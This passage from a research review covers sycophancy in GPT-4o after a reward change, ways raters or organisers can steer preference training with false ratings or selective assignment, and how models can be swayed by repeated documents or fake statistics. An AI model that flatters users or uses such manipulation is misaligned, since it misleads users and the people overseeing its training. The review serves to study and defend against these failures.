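The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that explanation to 29 April.

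Neither account gives the weights of the rewards, but a small change in them can alter a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point higher than an agreeable answer, and the thumbs ratings score the agreeable answer 3 points higher. The agreeable answer gets the higher combined reward once the thumbs ratings have more than a quarter of the total weight.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but this was another measure of approval, so it couldn't reveal a bias in approval. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

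Two days after completing the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release for bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

The episode is strong evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because several things changed at once. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

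### Raters who try to steer the model

A rater who cares how the finished model behaves may gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes preference training as an implicit voting rule, most notably Borda count. When every pair of answers is compared equally often, Borda count ranks answers by how many comparisons they win.

Suppose five raters compare an accurate answer, a flattering one and a useless one. Three of them rank the answers in that order. The other two put the flattering answer first and the accurate one second. The accurate answer wins eight pairwise comparisons and the flattering one wins seven. If the other two raters claim that the useless answer also beats the accurate one, the accurate answer drops to six wins and the flattering one comes first.

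*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for training on diverse preferences are open to manipulation. In one example, answers have two features, which could be friendliness and accuracy. Answer 1 scores 0.5 on each, and answer 2 scores 0.75 on friendliness and 0 on accuracy. One rater cares only about friendliness and the other only about accuracy, so answer 1 is worth a total of 1 to the two raters and answer 2 is worth 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like friendliness, answer 1's total falls to 0.5 and answer 2 wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

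One liar can ruin the result for a large group. Suppose ten raters each value a good answer at 0.1, and an eleventh claims that a bad answer is worth slightly more than 1. A method that adds up the stated values will choose the bad answer, even if the liar gains almost nothing from it.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to lotteries. Under these results, a strategyproof voting rule must let one voter decide, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

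For example, suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Letting a randomly chosen rater decide gives an average satisfaction of 0.01, while the compromise gives 0.99. The loss would be much smaller if the raters mostly agreed, and zero if they all had the same favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median weight on each feature. If a second rater who cares only about accuracy joins the two in the earlier example, the median weight on accuracy is 1 whatever the first rater claims, and answer 1 wins. The method isn't perfectly strategyproof when it estimates preferences from noisy comparisons, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

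This guarantee assumes that the trained model can set each feature independently of the others. Friendliness and accuracy may not be independent, because some corrections will annoy the user however politely the model puts them.

The method may also need an enormous amount of data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the bound on its loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

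leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the good options. The second term is as small as the first only when $n$ reaches $k^3$. For 100 raters, that is a million comparisons each.

The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. This fails when preferences are lopsided. If 30% of raters value a feature at 1 and the other 70% value it at −0.1, the average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1. The median rule would then train the model to avoid a feature that benefits the group as a whole, and adding more raters wouldn't help.

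Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a separate majority vote on each choice between two answers is exactly strategyproof. Raters can vote only for or against, so they can't exaggerate. But the vote ignores how strongly people feel, and the analysis doesn't cover how to estimate preferences from noisy data.

### Limits on the number of false ratings

Other training methods assume a corruption budget. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to $C$ of $K$ comparisons and give the learner an upper limit on $C$ in advance. The learner tries to improve its worst results. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, for instance, it maximises the average of the worst fifth. Its regret is of order

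$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly raters' choices respond to differences in quality. The $1/\alpha$ in the second term means that false ratings can do five times as much damage when $\alpha$ is 0.2 as when the learner cares about the overall average, because their effect may fall entirely on the worst results. Like He and colleagues' method, this one gives less weight to comparisons where the learner is very uncertain.

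Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with nine policies and 6,000 comparisons, 20 of which an adversary reversed. Across four kinds of attack, the method's average total regret was between about 2,600 and 2,700, roughly half that of a version that allowed for corruption but weighted every comparison equally. A learner that ignored possible corruption sometimes had lower regret because it was less cautious, but its confidence intervals became unreliable, failing in every trial with 80 reversed comparisons.

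A few saboteurs could produce 20 false ratings in 6,000. If a common preference for flattery decided 5% of comparisons, $C$ would rise to 300 and keep growing with $K$, as it does under any lasting bias.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) instead allow a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the data, below one half, to be false in any way. Their algorithms need to know $\epsilon$. Several agents learn from these data, and the aim is an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour, the bound on the distance from equilibrium includes a term nearly proportional to $\epsilon$. If they cover only the equilibrium and departures from it by one agent at a time, this term is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, and $\sqrt\epsilon$ is 0.1 when 1%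 of the data are false. Extra data can't remove this term. The first two of their three algorithms would take too long to run in practice. The third is faster but finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Honest ratings from carefully chosen raters

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows how an organiser can steer a model by choosing who rates what, even when every rating is honest. Suppose Alice calls 80% of health answers and 20% of politics answers unsafe, and Bob does the opposite. If Alice rates politics and Bob rates health, 20% of their ratings will be "unsafe". If they swap topics, 80% will be. Either way, each rater does the same amount of work and each answer gets the same number of ratings.

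In the experiments, the organiser uses each person's past ratings of similar items to predict how they would rate each new item. It then chooses the assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total, while keeping everyone's workload and the number of raters per item fixed. A rater who is equally harsh about everything adds the same amount to the total under any assignment, so the organiser can exploit only raters whose harshness varies by topic.

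Liu and colleagues first used recorded ratings of chatbot answers from the DICES dataset. In the two smallest tests, 104 people each rated three of 104 answers, and the organiser knew how each person had rated 100 earlier answers. The researchers used the new ratings to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to flag unsafe answers. They compared models trained under the organiser's assignment of answers to people with models trained under six assignments that ignored past ratings.

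| Test | Ratings per person | Change in share of new answers flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split of the data | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 people, second split | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, 144 training answers | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, 432 training answers | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point shift is unusually large. In an earlier comparison on the same split, the organiser raised the share of flagged answers from 16% to 72%. On the second split, it raised the share from 0% to 5%, which is statistically significant under some ways of calculating the uncertainty but not others. With a different language model, Mistral-7B, the shifts were 37 points on the first split and 2.4 points on the second.

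The last result isn't clearly different from zero, and it depends heavily on which ordinary assignments serve as the comparison. With the first two that the researchers tried, the estimate was −5.5 points. Pairs of models trained under the six ordinary assignments disagreed on an average of 13% of decisions in that test. So an organiser who assigns raters at random can also change what the model learns, but can't choose the direction of the change.

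The steering worked in both directions in a second dataset, where 48 people had rated how hazardous the situations in short road videos looked. An image model learned from each person's ratings of 18 of the 288 training videos. Steering upwards raised the model's hazard scores on new videos by 3.6 points out of 100 and the share it flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points. Steering downwards lowered the scores by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points.

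Upward steering hurt accuracy much more than downward steering. Ordinary assignments gave a mean squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0497 from predicting the same average rating for every video. Upward steering raised the error to 0.0485, so the model lost about 85% of its advantage over that simple guess. Downward steering raised it only to 0.0424, a loss of about 7%.

The researchers also checked that the organiser was exploiting people's reactions to particular content. They kept each rater's past deviations from the predicted ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. The difference between the models steered upwards and downwards then fell from 7.0 points to almost zero.

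Fixing half of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored people's ratings, reduced this difference from 7.0 to 2.8 points, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another image model. Both are reductions of about 61%, and nobody had to do more work. When each person had to rate a set number of videos from each of four content groups, the difference was 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the groups were unrelated to content. A similar rule for chatbot answers had no clear benefit and, on one measure, increased the organiser's influence by 24 percentage points. Such a rule depends on grouping items in a way that matches how people disagree.

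Liu and colleagues prove that an organiser who knows everyone's opinions can strongly influence the results of polling a suitably divided group by choosing who answers which question. In the smallest case, 27 people compare three options in pairs, and each comparison has a true majority of 15 to 12. Each person truthfully answers only one comparison, so each comparison gets nine answers. The organiser can assign people so that any of the comparisons comes out either 7 to 2 in favour of the true majority or 6 to 3 against it.

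The corruption budget in these experiments is zero, so there are no false ratings to detect. An auditor would also have to examine the assignments. But the organiser needs good records. In the video test with only 16 past ratings linked to each person, it was no longer clear that using the right person's history made a difference.

### How models weigh conflicting documents

A deployed model often has no record of whether a document's publisher has been right before. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which cues models use instead. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables with conflicting but equally plausible versions of an invented fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They then named an invented source for each table and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

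Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to government agencies and newspapers than to private individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the ranking of sources. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two tables came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources, and in that case the models still favoured the government's table. The models were responding mainly to the number of copies, so one person could outweigh an official source by posting the same thing twice.

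Models don't reliably favor the sources they say are credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models showed a significant preference in one direction when asked directly and in the opposite direction when choosing between documents. The tests used tables and multiple-choice questions, and the models had at most 72 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

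Models also prefer passages that fit what they learned in training, according to earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues. This preference resembles belief-based trust, and it gives an advantage to any document that repeats a model's errors.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that all four models tested moved further towards a clearly false claim as its named source became more prestigious. They moved 1 to 2 points on the paper's scale when the source was the World Health Organization. But the models moved away from claims stated in absolute terms, and moved further away when the source was more authoritative. Llama-3.3-70B shifted 3 points away from absolute claims attributed to the World Health Organization.

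A model can defer to an authority without flattering its user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets up a test to distinguish the two. It keeps the question and the wrong answer fixed, and attributes that answer either to a verified expert source or to a user who claims expertise. In Wang and colleagues' tests of flattery, described earlier, a user's claimed expertise had little effect.

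### Statistics that can't be right

A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source supported its figure with statistics that were sometimes impossible. It once reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate of 75%, the correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

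The researchers measured a source's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards that source's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the others average 82%, the source says 49% and the model estimates 55%, the source's influence is $27/33$, or 0.82.

Describing a plausible method gave the source a great deal of influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. A careful reader would have ignored the impossible statistics or trusted the source less because of them.

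When the researchers showed the six models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The models were much worse at spotting an impossible result in a marketing example. In the full discussion about customer retention, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they often endorsed the source even when they did question it.

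Warnings had mixed effects. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically changed little. Pradhan and Goley conclude that more specific warnings produce general scepticism rather than better judgment, but this is too strong for some of their own results. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether the statistics were consistent cut the influence of impossible ones by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. A detailed checklist had a similar effect on GPT-5.4, with reductions of 0.22 and 0.04. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction to check for consistency cut the influence of valid statistics slightly more than that of impossible ones.

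### What models do after a partner fails

Language models change how much they rely on a partner after seeing it fail. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they could rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompts stated how the partner's reliability worked and what each action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories. In most pairs, the two histories differed in what the partner had done, such as whether it had succeeded or failed.

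Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their choice in every pair where they should have and in none where they shouldn't have, but they didn't always make the best choice. Gemini chose correctly both times in 97% of pairs, DeepSeek in 94% and Sonnet in 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 36 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 81%.

In nine scenarios across the seven models, a model correctly changed or kept its choice but still picked a wrong action. In one of them, Gemini and Sonnet were too cautious. The best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and tie payment to performance after its failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead tied payment to performance after a success and bought an expensive guarantee after a failure.

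The models were also poor at deciding when to pay for an audit. In 32 scenarios, no available test was worth its price, but Sonnet bought one in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test with an expected saving of 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

Models can also judge reliability without knowing the rules. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), they had to identify the most reliable of several AI agents from a record of past interactions. Most models picked the right agent more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Leading models did so more than 85% of the time on GPQA, a set of harder science questions.

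These results are encouraging for ordinary unreliable partners, but a flatterer is a harder test. Chu and Huang didn't include a partner that adjusts its advice to the model's existing beliefs. A partner that repeated the model's answers would build a track record as good as the model's, just as an audited flatterer does.

### Defences tested on language models

Only some of the defences described in the earlier sections have been tried on language models. Others have support from simulations, recorded human judgments or mathematical proofs.

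| Defence | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|
| Turning a user's assertion into a question | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers | Retraining of an 8-billion-parameter language model |
| Training a model to ignore repetition | Gemma-3-4B |
| Keeping a record of advisers' reliability | Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, consulting six other language models |
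| Fixing half of the rating assignments in advance | Image models trained on recorded human ratings |
| Linear trust updates that reward honest forecasts | Recorded human forecasts of football games |
| Changing trust weights after audits (ESA and CESA-LinUCB) | Simulated choices, a grid and a simulated robot |
| Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons under a flip budget | A small simulation |
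| Taking the median of raters' preferences | Mathematical proof |

To defend against repetition, Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original would have without the repeated document. They combined this with an instruction to consider each source's credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed document, the effect of repetition fell from 46 to 10 percentage points, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked on kinds of source that the model hadn't seen during training. However, it preserves the model's initial ranking of sources, so it doesn't help if that ranking is wrong.

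A record of reliability can correct a bad ranking of advisers if somebody checks the answers. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), the consulting model updates its estimate of each adviser's reliability after verified feedback. When the researchers gave the six advisers more misleading information, the advisers' accuracy fell and so did the model's estimates. But the estimates didn't closely match the advisers' actual accuracy.

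After each check, the memory corrects a fraction $v/(1+v)$ of its error, where $v$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the adviser in that situation. It corrects half the error when $v$ is 1, but only about 5% once a long record has reduced $v$ to 0.05. Such small corrections leave the model open to the long betrayals described earlier, unless the system also discounts old evidence.
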